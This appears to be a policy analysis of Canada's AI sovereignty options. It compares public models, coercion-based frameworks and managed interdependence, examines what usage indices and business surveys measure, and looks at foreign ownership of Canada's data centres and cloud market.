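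A cheaper alternative would be to run a strong open-weight model on public machines in Canada, as a careful exit plan might already require. Engineers could adjust its tone, languages and rules about what to refuse, but they could not inspect most of its training data or learn whether its developers had used pirated books, because most developers do not publish that information. Someone who mainly fears losing access has little reason to pay for a Canadian model as long as others keep releasing good open ones. Schneier and Sanders care more about public control over choices such as what data to train on, which requires training a model from scratch.

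Schneier also thinks a public model would be a useful "bargaining chip" with commercial suppliers. Suppose a hospital network would pay up to C$10 million a year for the best model if it had no alternative, and a free public model would be worth C$8 million a year to it. Ignoring the cost of running the public model, the network should refuse to pay more than C$2 million a year for the best one. Taxpayers would gain even if the network never used the public model. But open-weight models already put some of this pressure on suppliers, so a Canadian public model would add only part of it.

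The strongest objection is that Ottawa may not be able to carry out the plan. The federal government's Phoenix payroll system has cost more than C$3.5 billion. Khan, speaking at the same webinar as Schneier, said the public service has struggled for decades with large digital projects. The Swiss avoided some of this risk by leaving the work to researchers who already ran a supercomputer. Canada could do the same with Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii, but their staff have mostly done research, which is different work from keeping a model running for millions of users.

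### Freedom from coercion

In *Sovereign by Design*, which the Munk School (2026) published in March, Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan propose that Canada own much less. They define sovereignty as freedom from coercion, so a country can buy foreign AI and still be sovereign if no supplier or government can use the purchase to coerce it. Mullin advised the Prime Minister's Office on economic policy, Khan advised the innovation minister, and both helped design the compute strategy, so they know the programme well but are partly judging their own work.

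One framework divides AI into seven layers: data and its governance, physical infrastructure, computer hardware, cloud infrastructure, foundation models (large general models that others build on), model operations and applications. It has five dimensions for assessing each layer: jurisdictional, operational, technological, societal and economic. For cloud infrastructure, the jurisdictional question is roughly whose courts can give the provider orders, and the operational question is whether the service would keep running in a dispute.

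RBC reprints the result as a map of sovereignty risks, to which Khan also contributed. Each combination gets one of four ratings, according to how few suppliers Canada relies on and how easily it could replace them:

- Low risk means that Canada has its own capacity, varied suppliers or ready substitutes.
- Moderate means a real dependency that allies, partial Canadian capacity or workarounds can soften.
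- High means heavy reliance on a few foreign providers, with few substitutes in the near term. A cut-off would do serious harm and take a long time to get around.
- Critical means one or a few foreign sources and almost no alternative, even among allies. Losing them could halt AI services and spread through the other layers.

Mullin and Khan single out cloud infrastructure and computer hardware as critical chokepoints. Their ratings measure how bad a cut-off would be, but not how likely it is or what it would cost to prevent, so a map based on them cannot serve as a list of priorities. They recommend very different remedies for the two chokepoints. They want Canada to build more of its own cloud, where Khan thinks the country has real control. He doubts that Canada could have much effect on the chip supply chain within five to ten years, so for hardware they propose spreading purchases among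 allies and bargaining with Canada's energy and critical minerals. Mullin suggests that Taiwan might guarantee chips in return for guaranteed access to Canadian resources.

Their plan for the cloud depends on how sensitive the data is. National-security systems would run on machines that Canadian institutions control. Other sensitive systems would run on commercial clouds in Canada that are subject only to Canadian law. Everything else could stay with the global providers, with contracts to protect it. Khan contrasts a chatbot that drafts blog posts with the Canada Revenue Agency's taxpayer records (Policy Options).

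This works only if officials sort the data correctly, and they now often classify too much of it as secret. Marking a harmless file as sensitive would send it to the most expensive cloud and might keep it away from the best AI tools. Mullin and Khan therefore want new classification rules and one body to coordinate the six or more federal departments and agencies that share responsibility for digital policy (Digital Journal's *Canada helped invent AI, but may end up renting it back*).

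For models, they suggest either supporting Cohere or pooling compute with other middle powers to build open-source systems, according to Hemmadi (2026). Khan would go further and form a standing group of trusted countries that share compute, align safety standards and buy together to get better terms. St-Pierre and Karam, who work for the consulting firm Levio, want Canada to host "data embassies", where allies could process sensitive data under Canadian law, with Canadian electricity and operators. Allies may find this less attractive than it sounds, because Germany, for example, would be accepting from Canada the same dependence on another country's law that Canada wants to escape. Estonia, which keeps copies of its state records in Luxembourg, got a treaty that gives the site protections like those of an embassy, and Canada would probably have to offer something similar.

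Taxpayers would pay the extra cost of Canadian control only for the most sensitive work, and allies would share the cost of models. Canada would give up some say over those shared models, and much of the profit from the foreign AI it kept using. Stein noted that if freedom from coercion is the measure, it matters whether a cloud provider is American or Korean. That would matter much less to someone at the Council of Canadian Innovators, since the profits leave Canada either way. Mullin and Khan want government to be an early customer for Canadian AI firms, but their definition doesn't require it, because a country could be free from coercion and still have no AI industry.

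### How much dependence to accept

Mullin told the webinar that almost anything that makes Canada less vulnerable at some layer would help. This is true, but a finance minister also needs to know when to stop. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) try to find a stopping point with a formal model. They draw on the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued in the 1970s that states tied together by trade exercise power largely by managing their dependence on one another. Singh and Sengupta call the AI version "managed interdependence" and apply their model to India and the Gulf states. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity.

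In the model, a government divides a fixed budget among data, compute, AI models and "norms", meaning that AI fits local languages and values. Each extra dollar spent on any one of them adds less than the last. Data and compute also multiply each other's effect on how far a country controls its own AI models. A country that scores 0.8 out of 1 on data and 0.1 on compute has a product of 0.08, while one that scores 0.45 on each has the same total but a product of about 0.2.

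The government also chooses how open to be, on a scale from 0, complete isolation, to 1, full integration with foreign suppliers and researchers. Openness brings ideas, talent and cheaper tools, but each further step brings less. The risk from depending on others rises steadily. The government tries to make this total as large as possible:

*W* = α*S* + (1 − α)*G*(*O*) − λ*P*(*O*)

Here *S* is the country's overall sovereignty score, *G* is the benefit of openness *O*, and *P* is the exposure that openness brings. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, and λ is how averse it is to risk. It follows that the government should spread its money so that the next dollar adds the same amount of sovereignty wherever it is spent, and should increase openness until one more step brings as much risk as benefit.

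Applied to Canada, the first rule favours data. Ottawa has put C$2 billion into compute, but researchers still struggle to use health records from more than one province. Under the model, the next dollar might do more good if it were spent on making those records usable than on buying chips.

Singh and Sengupta's second rule, that isolation and full openness are rarely best, is less informative than it looks because it depends on numbers that nobody has measured for Canada. In their equations, partial openness is best only within a certain range of risk, and that range is narrow if the benefits of openness level off slowly. A small change in the estimated risk can then change the best choice from isolation to full openness, or the reverse.

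The equations also leave out the best reason for owning a fallback, which is that it should make foreign suppliers less risky to use. Spending on domestic compute raises the sovereignty score but has no effect on that risk. In practice, a hospital that can move to a Canadian system in a week runs less risk when it uses an American one. Singh and Sengupta come close to this point when they advise India to keep domestic fallbacks for critical work and put exit clauses in cloud contracts. If the equations included this effect, a country that owned more could also safely be more open, which is close to what Mullin and Khan believe.

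### Sovereignty for sale

Any of these plans could end with Canada buying "sovereignty" from the companies it wants to depend on less. Yew and colleagues studied the corporate blog of Nvidia, which has promoted the phrase "sovereign AI" more than almost anyone. Nvidia tells governments that they need to produce their own intelligence on their own infrastructure, and sells them the chips to do it. It also offers companies "self-sovereign AI", partly as a way to cope with government scrutiny. Microsoft and Amazon sell sovereign clouds in Europe. Researchers at the Dutch institute Clingendael call this "digital sovereignty washing" because customers still depend on American firms.

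Yew and colleagues compare this with oil in the twentieth-century Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, described its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership and a national project. When governments later took over their oil industries, they often still depended on foreign experts, because the companies had mainly trained local workers to operate particular machines. Nvidia's software for building models could create a similar dependence. Anyone can download it, but using it in a finished product requires a licence that starts at US$4,500 per chip per year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips could owe US$45 million a year, even if it were Canadian-owned.

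The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because oil companies came to extract a resource and AI companies come to sell. Buying chips also protects a country in a way that renting does not, because a chip in a Canadian building keeps working if relations with Washington sour, at least until it wears out or needs an update. A minister should still ask what the country could do if the supplier left.

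They propose judging such deals by technology transfer, meaning how much skill and control the buyer gains. Ottawa could ask whether staff are learning general methods or one vendor's tools, and whether Canadians can change and retrain the model without the vendor's software. It could also ask who gets the data from everyday use, which can be valuable. Backing companies is the option most likely to fail this test, because a Canadian firm can win a sovereignty contract and largely resell foreign technology. Schneier and Sanders's open model would do best, since anyone could inspect and retrain it, though the Swiss supercomputer behind Apertus also runs on Nvidia chips.

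### Worse and dearer

Even a truly Canadian supplier may be a poor choice. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that sovereign clouds raise costs, slow growth and often end up as stranded investments, without improving technical security. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, would reserve the strictest requirements for defence, intelligence and classified systems. For other systems, it prefers "control by design, not duplication", which means encryption keys that the customer holds, spare suppliers and contracts that are easy to leave.

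ITIF and the Munk School would both match the protection to the data, but they disagree on whether contracts and encryption are enough for sensitive civilian records. A contract cannot release an American company from an American court order, and a federal white paper acknowledges that Ottawa cannot assure full sovereignty when its provider is subject to foreign law (Policy Options (2026)). Mullin and Khan have the better argument for sensitive civilian records, even though their approach costs more.

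European governments are finding out how much worse the alternatives to American software are. France has told its 2.5 million state civil servants to switch from Microsoft Teams and Zoom to a domestic platform by 2027. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved 44,000 employee accounts from Microsoft to open-source software. These switches are possible partly because email and video calls change little from year to year, so a domestic version can catch up and stay level. A frontier model is much harder to replace. Protecting a domestic supplier is also least risky when it still has to win customers abroad, because foreign buyers have no reason to accept a bad Canadian product. Mullin notes that Cohere is signing deals with French and German defence companies that do not want American models. These deals are better evidence of Cohere's quality than a Canadian government contract would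 be, though they show only that it can beat other non-American suppliers.

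## Does Canada lead in using AI? What the usage figures measure

Much of the case that Canada leads in using AI comes from Anthropic. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) named Canada and Singapore among the countries that use Claude, the company's AI assistant, most per person. Less than nine months later, ISED wrote in the national strategy that Canada has "a major adoption gap". Anthropic had counted conversations with one chatbot, while ISED was mainly quoting a survey of businesses. Canada's 15th place for individual use comes from Microsoft, which estimates how many people use any generative AI product.

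### Conversations with Claude

The Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of people aged 15 to 64:

AUI = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

In August 2025, Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations, of which about 20,400 came from Canada. Appel and colleagues' index divides a country's share of use by its share of population, so a country with 2 percent of each scores 1. They put Canada's share of use at 2.1 percent and its index at 2.91, so they must have used a population share of about 0.72 percent (2.1 ÷ 0.72 = 2.9). Canada ranked eighth, behind Israel (7.00), Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, the United States (3.62) and Estonia.

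That population share is larger than Canada's share of the world's working-age population, which is roughly 0.5 percent (about 27 million of some 5.3 billion people). Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and some other countries, and its figures are consistent with a total that excludes them. If the total had included everyone, Canada's index would have been about 4, with no change in how much Canadians use Claude.

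The choice of total also affects the trend. For February 2026, Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) lists Canada sixth, one place ahead of Australia, which scored 4.1. Canada's index was therefore about 4.1 or higher, roughly two-fifths above its August score of 2.91. But Australia also scored 4.10 in August, when it had 1.9 percent of Claude use, compared with 1.6 percent in February. Its score could stay the same only if Anthropic changed the population figures it divides by. If the same change applied to Canada, its share of Claude use rose from 2.1 percent to about 2.5 percent or a little more, a gain of roughly a fifth.

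Anthropic counts conversations, so one person who opens forty chats a week counts as much as forty people who open one each. The country figures for 2025 cover free and Pro accounts on Anthropic's own site, but leave out businesses that connect Claude to their own software and everyone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot instead. A country can score well because its people use a lot of AI or because they prefer Claude. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged another gap: "Chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI." Claude now does much of its work in long tasks, such as writing software, that may run for hours after a single instruction.

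Not all of this use is economic. In Australia, 46 percent of Claude conversations in February were for work and 47 percent were personal, and Anthropic found similar shares in other rich English-speaking countries. Canadians use Claude for a slightly narrower range of tasks than their closest peers. Their 100 most common tasks made up 50.2 percent of use, compared with 47.7 percent in the United States and 52.3 percent worldwide.

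### People who use any AI product

Microsoft's AI user share is an estimate of the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, whoever made it, during a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how it works for 147 economies. They start from anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's own systems, chiefly Windows computers, and scale the result up to the whole population. In outline:

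AI user share ≈ share of tracked users who used an AI product × adjustments for device access, phone use and internet access

Suppose half the active Windows users in a country opened a chatbot during the quarter, and 80 percent of working-age people had a device and an internet connection. The estimate would start at 40 percent, and Microsoft would then correct it for people who use phones or computers that don't run Windows.

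Those corrections are the weak point, because much chatbot use happens on phones, which Microsoft largely cannot observe. If Canadians who own Macs and iPhones use AI more than Windows users do, the Canadian estimate is too low. The measure also does little to separate occasional users from heavy ones. Microsoft counts only people whose devices show a minimum of activity, but that minimum covers all activity, not just AI use, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Someone who works in spreadsheets all day and asks a chatbot one question in three months could count the same as a programmer who uses one every hour.

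Canada's figure is high and growing, but other countries' figures are growing faster. Microsoft (2026) ranked Canada 13th for the first half of 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked it 14th for the second half of that year, with 35.0 percent, and 15th for the first quarter of 2026, with 37.3 percent. This gain of 2.3 percentage points was the third smallest among the 25 leading countries. The exact ranks mean little here, since only one percentage point separated Israel in 13th from South Korea in 16th.

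According to a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), Microsoft's next edition, published in September, ranks South Korea 12th for the second quarter, after the largest gain of any country. South Korea had been one place behind Canada, so it almost certainly passed Canada, which will have dropped to 16th unless it passed another country. Microsoft credits much of Asia's recent growth in AI use to models that work better in Asian languages. English speakers had good models earlier, so Canada's fall in the ranking probably reflects the loss of that head start, and there is no sign that Canadians are using AI less.

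### The same countries in the opposite order

Here are the two measures for five members of the G7, from Appel and colleagues and from Microsoft's first-quarter edition.

| Country | AUI, August 2025 | AI user share, second half of 2025 | AI user share, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.62 | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Canada | 2.91 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| United Kingdom | 2.67 | 38.9% | 42.2% |
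| France | 1.94 | 44.0% | 47.8% |
| Germany | 1.84 | 28.6% | 31.1% |

The first four countries rank in exactly opposite orders on Claude use and AI users. Of the four, the United States has the highest Claude use and the fewest AI users, while France has the lowest Claude use and the most AI users. Germany is last on Claude use and close to last on users, so the two measures sometimes agree.

Per person of working age, Americans had 1.24 times as many Claude conversations as Canadians in August 2025. But Microsoft estimated that the share of working-age Americans using any AI was about 0.81 times the Canadian share. Both figures can be right if the average American AI user had about one and a half times as many Claude conversations as the average Canadian one (1.24 ÷ 0.81). Americans who use AI may use it more, they may be more likely to choose Claude over ChatGPT, or Microsoft's corrections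 for phones may work less well in one country than in the other. These two datasets are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Country figures for ChatGPT would help because it has far more users than Claude, so a preference for one product would distort the figures less. A household survey would help more, because interviewers can ask a random sample of people which AI tools they use, how often, on what device and whether for work. However, people misremember, and some do not know that a feature in their phone is AI. Statistics Canada has announced a programme, TechStat, meant to cover individuals and employees as well as businesses.

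### How much of it is income

Rich countries use more AI. Across countries with at least 200 conversations in the August 2025 sample, Appel and colleagues found that income alone accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the Claude index. A country with 1 percent more output per working-age person tends to have an index about 0.7 percent higher. Anthropic suggests this is because the countries with the heaviest use mostly have good internet connections and many office and professional jobs. Misra and colleagues also found that Microsoft's measure rises strongly with GDP.

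Under that relationship, income accounts for most of the gap between Canada's index and India's. Canada's output per working-age person is roughly 20 times India's at market exchange rates, which predicts an index about eight times as high (20<sup>0.69</sup> ≈ 8). Canada's index was nearly eleven times as high, 2.91 against 0.27. American output per working-age person is about 1.6 times Canada's, which predicts an American index some 38 percent higher than Canada's. It was 24 percent higher, so Canada does slightly better relative to the United States than its income predicts.

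Income explains the order among rich countries much less well. Britain, France and Germany have roughly Canada's income, yet their indexes run from 1.84 to 2.67. Australia is somewhat richer and scored 4.10. English may be part of the reason, since it is an official language in five of the top eight countries in August 2025, though not in South Korea, which was fifth. The United States, one of the richest countries, ranked 21st on Microsoft's measure in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

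Canada's wealth, then, puts it among the leading 20 or so countries but does not explain why it is sixth or 15th. Canada is unlikely to lose its place to poorer countries soon. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared August with November 2025 and found that the gaps between high-use and low-use countries had hardly changed.

### Businesses that use AI to make what they sell

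Each spring since 2024, Statistics Canada's Canadian Survey on Business Conditions has asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months. *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (Statistics Canada, 2026) reports that 6.1 percent said yes in 2024, 12.2 percent in 2025 and 19.2 percent in 2026. These are shares of all businesses with employees, and the agency weights the answers so that the sample matches the economy. Businesses count equally regardless of size, so a bakery with three employees affects the figure as much as a bank with 80,000.

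The agency invited 21,105 businesses to take the 2026 survey, and 9,251 answered between 1 April and 6 May, so their reference periods run roughly from one spring to the next. Because the sample covers only businesses with employees, it misses self-employed designers, translators and consultants, who may be some of the keenest users of AI.

The wording also leaves out some uses of AI. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft job advertisements is not using AI to produce its product, so a careful manager would answer no. Managers may also not know that their staff use AI. If twenty people at an engineering firm use ChatGPT on their own accounts, they could add twenty users to Microsoft's estimate without changing Statistics Canada's.

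In another respect the question is broader than Microsoft's, because it includes older kinds of AI, such as software that inspects parts on an assembly line. Of the businesses that said yes, only 24.8 percent reported using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 28.2 percent reported virtual agents or chatbots, each about 5 percent of all Canadian businesses. The true share using large language models is probably higher, since an owner who summarises contracts with ChatGPT may well have ticked "text analytics" (34.5 percent) instead.

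AI use varies widely by industry. In information and cultural industries, 42.3 percent of businesses used it, as did 40.4 percent in finance and insurance, compared with 9.2 percent in construction, 7.9 percent in wholesale trade and 4.5 percent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. Businesses in cities were about twice as likely to use it as rural ones. AI was used by 25.0 percent of businesses between three and ten years old and 15.0 percent of those more than twenty years old.

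The rate varied only moderately with business size. It was 27.8 percent among businesses with 100 or more employees and 19.9 percent, slightly above the average, among those with one to four. Weighting the figures by jobs would therefore not change the overall rate much. By a rough calculation, a little over a fifth of employees work for a business that uses AI in what it sells.

Businesses show some signs of using AI more deeply. Among businesses that use AI, the share using systems that make decisions with AI rose from 5.7 percent in 2025 to 13.7 percent in 2026. As a share of all businesses, it rose from about 0.7 to 2.6 percent.

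### Canadian firms and everyone else's

ISED puts AI adoption among small and medium-sized firms at about 8 percent in Canada, against 18 percent in France, 26 percent in Germany and between 29 and 42 percent in the leading Nordic countries. But the 8 percent cannot come from the same survey as the 12 percent that ISED gives for all Canadian businesses, because small and medium-sized firms make up well over 95 percent of those businesses. If 8 percent of them used AI, the rate for all businesses would be at most about 10 percent, even if every large company used it.

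The European figures resemble those that Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, publishes for firms with ten or more employees, based on a list of AI technologies. Statistics Canada includes firms with a single employee and asks only about producing goods and services. On Statistics Canada's 2026 figure of 19.2 percent, Canada looks about level with France and well behind Germany and the Nordic countries. A gap of a few points between surveys that ask different questions is weak evidence of a real difference, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one with Denmark or Finland.

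Canada compares more favourably with the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that AI is spreading fast among American consumers and firms, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. It finds little effect on national productivity so far. The two countries' rates are not directly comparable, because an American census survey covers the previous two weeks while Statistics Canada covers a year, and a shorter period counts fewer occasional users. In both countries, people have taken up AI well ahead of the firms they work for.

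### Why firms say they do not use it

The most common reason, given by 40.0 percent of businesses in the 2026 survey, was that AI was not relevant to them. The main obstacles were cybersecurity or privacy, at 13.4 percent, and cost, at 10.6 percent. A shortage of skilled workers must have been less common overall, although 20.9 percent of information and cultural businesses reported it.

The businesses that use AI most also report the most obstacles. Among information and cultural businesses, the heaviest users, 30.9 percent reported concerns about privacy and security, and 23.6 percent about cost. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, 30.0 percent named privacy or security, compared with 11.6 percent of those with one to four. Firms seem to discover the obstacles when they start using AI seriously. Health care and social assistance may be an exception, because hospitals and clinics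 know the rules on patient records before they buy any AI tools. In that sector, 26.4 percent of businesses reported privacy concerns and 17.6 percent reported regulatory ones.

Some of the owners in the 40 percent are right, at least for now, because a business such as a small fishing crew has little use for a language model. Others may not know that AI could prepare their quotes, answer customers' emails at night or check their invoices. The difference matters for policy because training and demonstrations would sway the second group but not the first, and the survey cannot separate them. A follow-up that showed a sample of these businesses a tool built for their own trade, and then asked again, would give Ottawa a better idea of how many are persuadable.

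### Trust and training

ISED thinks "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints" on adoption, based on an international survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries in the survey for AI training and literacy, and 42nd for trust in AI systems. Only 24 percent of Canadians reported any AI training. Fewer than four in ten said they had moderate or high knowledge of AI, and less than half thought they could use AI tools effectively. About as many Canadians thought AI harmful to society (36 percent) as thought it beneficial (34 percent), and half saw it as a threat to humanity.

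These answers are self-reported, and people in different countries rate themselves differently. In poorer countries, online surveys also tend to reach better-educated city dwellers, who are more likely to have had training and to like new technology. So the exact rank is doubtful. The 24 percent figure is more useful because whether someone has taken a course is a matter of fact.

Low trust does not seem to have kept Canadians from using chatbots. Canada ranked 42nd on trust but 15th in Microsoft's estimate of use, and people often use things they distrust, such as social media. ISED's argument that Canadians must trust AI before they will use it therefore fits individuals poorly. It fits businesses better, because a firm is responsible for its customers' data, and firms named privacy most often as an obstacle. More trust would be good only if the systems deserve it, since some caution is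 useful, as when a patient checks a chatbot's advice with a pharmacist.

The evidence for a shortage of training is stronger. Statistics Canada found that only 32.0 percent of businesses that used AI had trained existing employees to use it, which is about 6 percent of all Canadian businesses. The rate was 68.1 percent among AI users with 100 or more employees and 24.0 percent among those with one to four.

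ISED promises free AI literacy training for all Canadians. It also plans to reach a million students entering post-secondary education and to double its programme for schoolteachers to more than 3,000 educators, a small share of Canada's roughly 400,000 schoolteachers.

### Why the strategy says 12 percent, and what 60 percent requires

Statistics Canada published the 19.2 percent figure on 11 June 2026, a week after Carney launched the strategy. ISED was using the latest published figure, from the spring of 2025. Statistics Canada had finished collecting the 2026 answers on 6 May but had not released them by the launch. Business use grew by more than half between the two surveys. ISED also quoted a forecast, based on businesses' own plans, that 14.5 percent would use AI by mid-2026. The actual share was almost five percentage points higher.

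The delay matters because ISED set its target from the old figure. It wants adoption to rise "from 12 percent today to 60 percent by 2034". Starting from 12 percent in 2026, adoption would have to rise by 6 percentage points a year for eight years, but from the true starting point of 19.2 percent it would have to rise by 5.1. Adoption rose by 6.1 points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys and by 7.0 points in the following year. If it kept rising by 7 points a year, Canada would reach 60 percent in 2032, two years early.

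Growth in AI use will probably slow, because new technologies usually spread quickly among the firms they suit best and then more slowly among the rest. Of all businesses, 19.2 percent already use AI and 40.0 percent call it irrelevant, which leaves 40.8 percent in between. Reaching the 60 percent target would take exactly 40.8 more points, so Canada can meet it only if every business in between takes up AI or many of those that now see no use for it change their minds. The share of all businesses using AI would also have to be well above the current share in information and cultural industries.

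Canada could meet the target more easily, but with much less benefit, as software companies add AI to the accounting, scheduling and customer-service programs that small businesses already pay for. A garage whose booking software starts writing its reminder messages could truthfully report using AI without having changed anything itself. Dippel's complaint about firms that buy licences and think they have adopted AI would then apply to the whole country. A better target would measure how many businesses have changed how they do some of their work, or what share of employees use AI every week.

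Statistics Canada plans to publish new statistics from TechStat in 2027 on how common AI is among firms and what benefits and difficulties they report. These could allow a better target. But if the agency also changes the survey question, the new figures won't be comparable with the series that began at 6.1 percent, and ministers will have to say which measure the 60 percent target refers to.

### The lead that Canada does have

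None of these measures puts Canada first. The best case for Canadian leadership comes from the Claude index. In February 2026, Canada ranked sixth in Claude use per working-age person, behind the United States and Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg and Switzerland, which each have about 10 million people or fewer. Among countries with more than 20 million people, Canada ranked second, with Australia close behind.

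By Microsoft's count of people who use any AI product, Canada is ahead of the United States and Germany but behind Australia, Britain, Spain and France. This is a good position for a large country, though the gap between Canada and the countries ahead of it has been growing. Canadian businesses do not lead on any measure, and the training figures are poor.

For people who would put adoption first, this shifts the focus towards firms. ISED plans to give every post-secondary student access to AI agents, but students are probably among the Canadians who need the least encouragement to use AI. A subsidy would achieve more if it went to small employers who have never seen an AI tool for their trade, or who have bought one but not trained anyone to use it.

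People who worry about ownership can cite the Claude index as evidence, because it measures how heavily Canadians use one American company's product. When the index rises, more of the country's work and study depends on Anthropic.

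## Who owns the computing power, models and patents that Canadians rely on

Ownership is as hard to measure as use, because the answer depends on what one counts. American companies own nearly a third of the data centres in Canada, but three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 85 percent of the country's public cloud market. A data centre owned by a Canadian company may be full of machines owned by American ones.

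### Four tests for a data centre

A data centre can be Canadian in four ways: it is located in Canada, a Canadian company owns and runs it, Canadians own the chips inside it, or its operator is subject only to Canadian law. Location determines which power grid supplies the site and which courts and police can physically reach it. The owner chooses when to expand, which customers to take and whether to sell. Whoever owns the chips can remove them. The operator's legal ties determine which governments can order it to hand over data or stop a service.

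CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, runs a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, with Cohere as its main customer. The site is Canadian only by location, and its chips come from Nvidia. The Canadian law firm BLG (2026) advises that under the US CLOUD Act, American courts can make a US company produce data stored in Canada. This also applies to data held by a Canadian subsidiary that its American parent controls in practice.

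Bell's new data centre at Sherwood, outside Regina, seems to be the opposite case. Bell is a Canadian company and will spend about C$1.7 billion on the 300 MW site, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre*. It will construct the buildings, secure the power, connect the site to its fibre network and protect it against cyberattacks. But it will not buy the AI chips, which are expensive and go out of date quickly. Two American cloud companies will bring their own. Cerebras, a California company that designs unusually large chips, will take 160 MW and CoreWeave the other 140. The industry calls this wholesale colocation, in which tenants rent large parts of a building on long contracts and install their own hardware, according to Fasken (2026), another law firm.

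The tenants' hardware will be worth far more than the buildings. Bell (2026) projected that the site would generate up to C$12 billion in economic value for Saskatchewan. According to Policy Options, Bell's chief executive later explained that this figure combines the company's C$1.7 billion with roughly C$10 billion of tenants' equipment. On those numbers, American companies will own about 85 percent, by value, of what goes into the site (10 ÷ 11.7).

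American law will reach Sherwood too. Balsillie Papers (2026) lists BCE, Bell's parent, among the Canadian companies whose American connections expose them to US courts, and Bell bought an American internet provider, Ziply Fiber, in 2025. This exposure hardly matters at Sherwood, because Bell is mainly the landlord. The tenants will hold their customers' data, and American courts can reach them directly. A Canadian hospital that rented chips from CoreWeave would therefore have much the same legal protection in Saskatchewan as in Ontario.

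As the owner, Bell collects the rent and keeps the buildings and the power connection if a tenant leaves. Policy Options objects that the tenant would take the hardware with it, and that no published term obliges tenants to stay. Bell says it has long-term commitments and upfront payments.

The four tests also do not cover who uses the machines. Cambridge, which fails three of them, mainly serves a Canadian AI company. Sherwood has a Canadian owner, but CoreWeave's customers include Microsoft and OpenAI, and Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 MW of computing across its sites. Bell says that "a significant portion" of Sherwood's power will go to sovereign computing, and it may resell some of Cerebras's capacity to Canadian governments and businesses, but it has not published how much.

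### Three hundred megawatts, or ten thousand

The most quoted figure for Canada's AI capacity comes from *Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) report by Shandal, Singh and colleagues (2026). It estimates that Canada had 0.3 GW (300 MW) of AI data centres in 2025, roughly 1.6 percent of a world total of about 19 GW, excluding China. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) still gave 300 MW as the current figure in November 2026, although some new capacity has probably opened since 2025.

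Canada's data centres of all kinds, including those that host websites, bank records and email, had 1.4 GW of capacity in service in September 2025, against 40.6 GW in the United States in early 2026, according to Williams, Hulecki and colleagues in *Data centres in Canada*. The United States has 29 times as much capacity and about eight times as many people, so it has about three and a half times as much capacity per person. If the BCG estimate is right, AI accounts for about a fifth of Canada's total.

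Much larger figures include data centres that have not been built. Electrical Industry's *DC Byte* (2025) reports that Canada had passed 10 GW in September 2025, based on a market study by the data firm DC Byte. That total combines sites in service, under construction, committed and at an early stage, and the last two groups make up more than three-quarters of it. A single proposal, Wonder Valley in Alberta, accounts for 5.6 GW. Few of the projects proposed across the country have announced any customers, according to The Logic, and lenders generally want a customer with good credit before they finance construction. Investors can use the 10 GW figure to judge what Canada might have in 2035, but it does not measure what a Canadian company can rent now.

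Forecasts of what Canada needs vary almost as much. Shandal and colleagues think about 1.3 GW would serve Canadian AI work in 2030, and they count up to 4 GW of announced capacity for that year. ISED expects commercial users in Canada to need 5.5 GW by then. The gap may come from foreign customers, whom BCG counts separately. Including exports, BCG's total for 2030 is 3 to 8 GW. The BCG report argues that Canada should build for export. One of its co-authors has a stake in that conclusion because he is the chief executive of Capital Power, which sells electricity.

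Canada is weakest in public computing, meaning machines that governments and universities provide for research. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2025) ranked Canada last in the G7 in October 2025, when the United States had almost 90 times as much public computing power. Per person, the United States has about 11 times as much, a gap roughly three times the one for data centres in general. Ottawa's planned supercomputer would narrow the gap in public computing.

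### A third of the sites and most of the spending

American companies owned nearly a third of Canada's data centres in September 2025, according to Kasonga's (2025) report for the Investigative Journalism Foundation, *American firms own nearly a third of Canada’s data centres*. Signal49 counts nearly 300 sites in Canada. A count of sites ignores differences in capacity, and the American share of capacity may be larger, since DC Byte's *Canada’s Data Center Market* names Vantage, Cologix and Compass as the dominant operators, and all three have American head offices.

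In 2023 the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the infrastructure arm of Brookfield, the Toronto investment group, bought Compass, which is run from Dallas. Its Canadian sites are therefore American if classified by head office and Canadian if classified by shareholder, but American courts can reach the company either way.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 85 percent of Canada's public cloud market, compared with 66 percent worldwide, according to a June 2026 report by the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project that Global News (2026) covered. Public cloud means computing that anyone can rent over the internet. CFJC Today gives the Canadian split as 42 percent for Amazon, 31 for Microsoft and 12 for Google. These shares measure who sells computing, and these companies can own a much smaller share of the data centres because they also lease space from other landlords.

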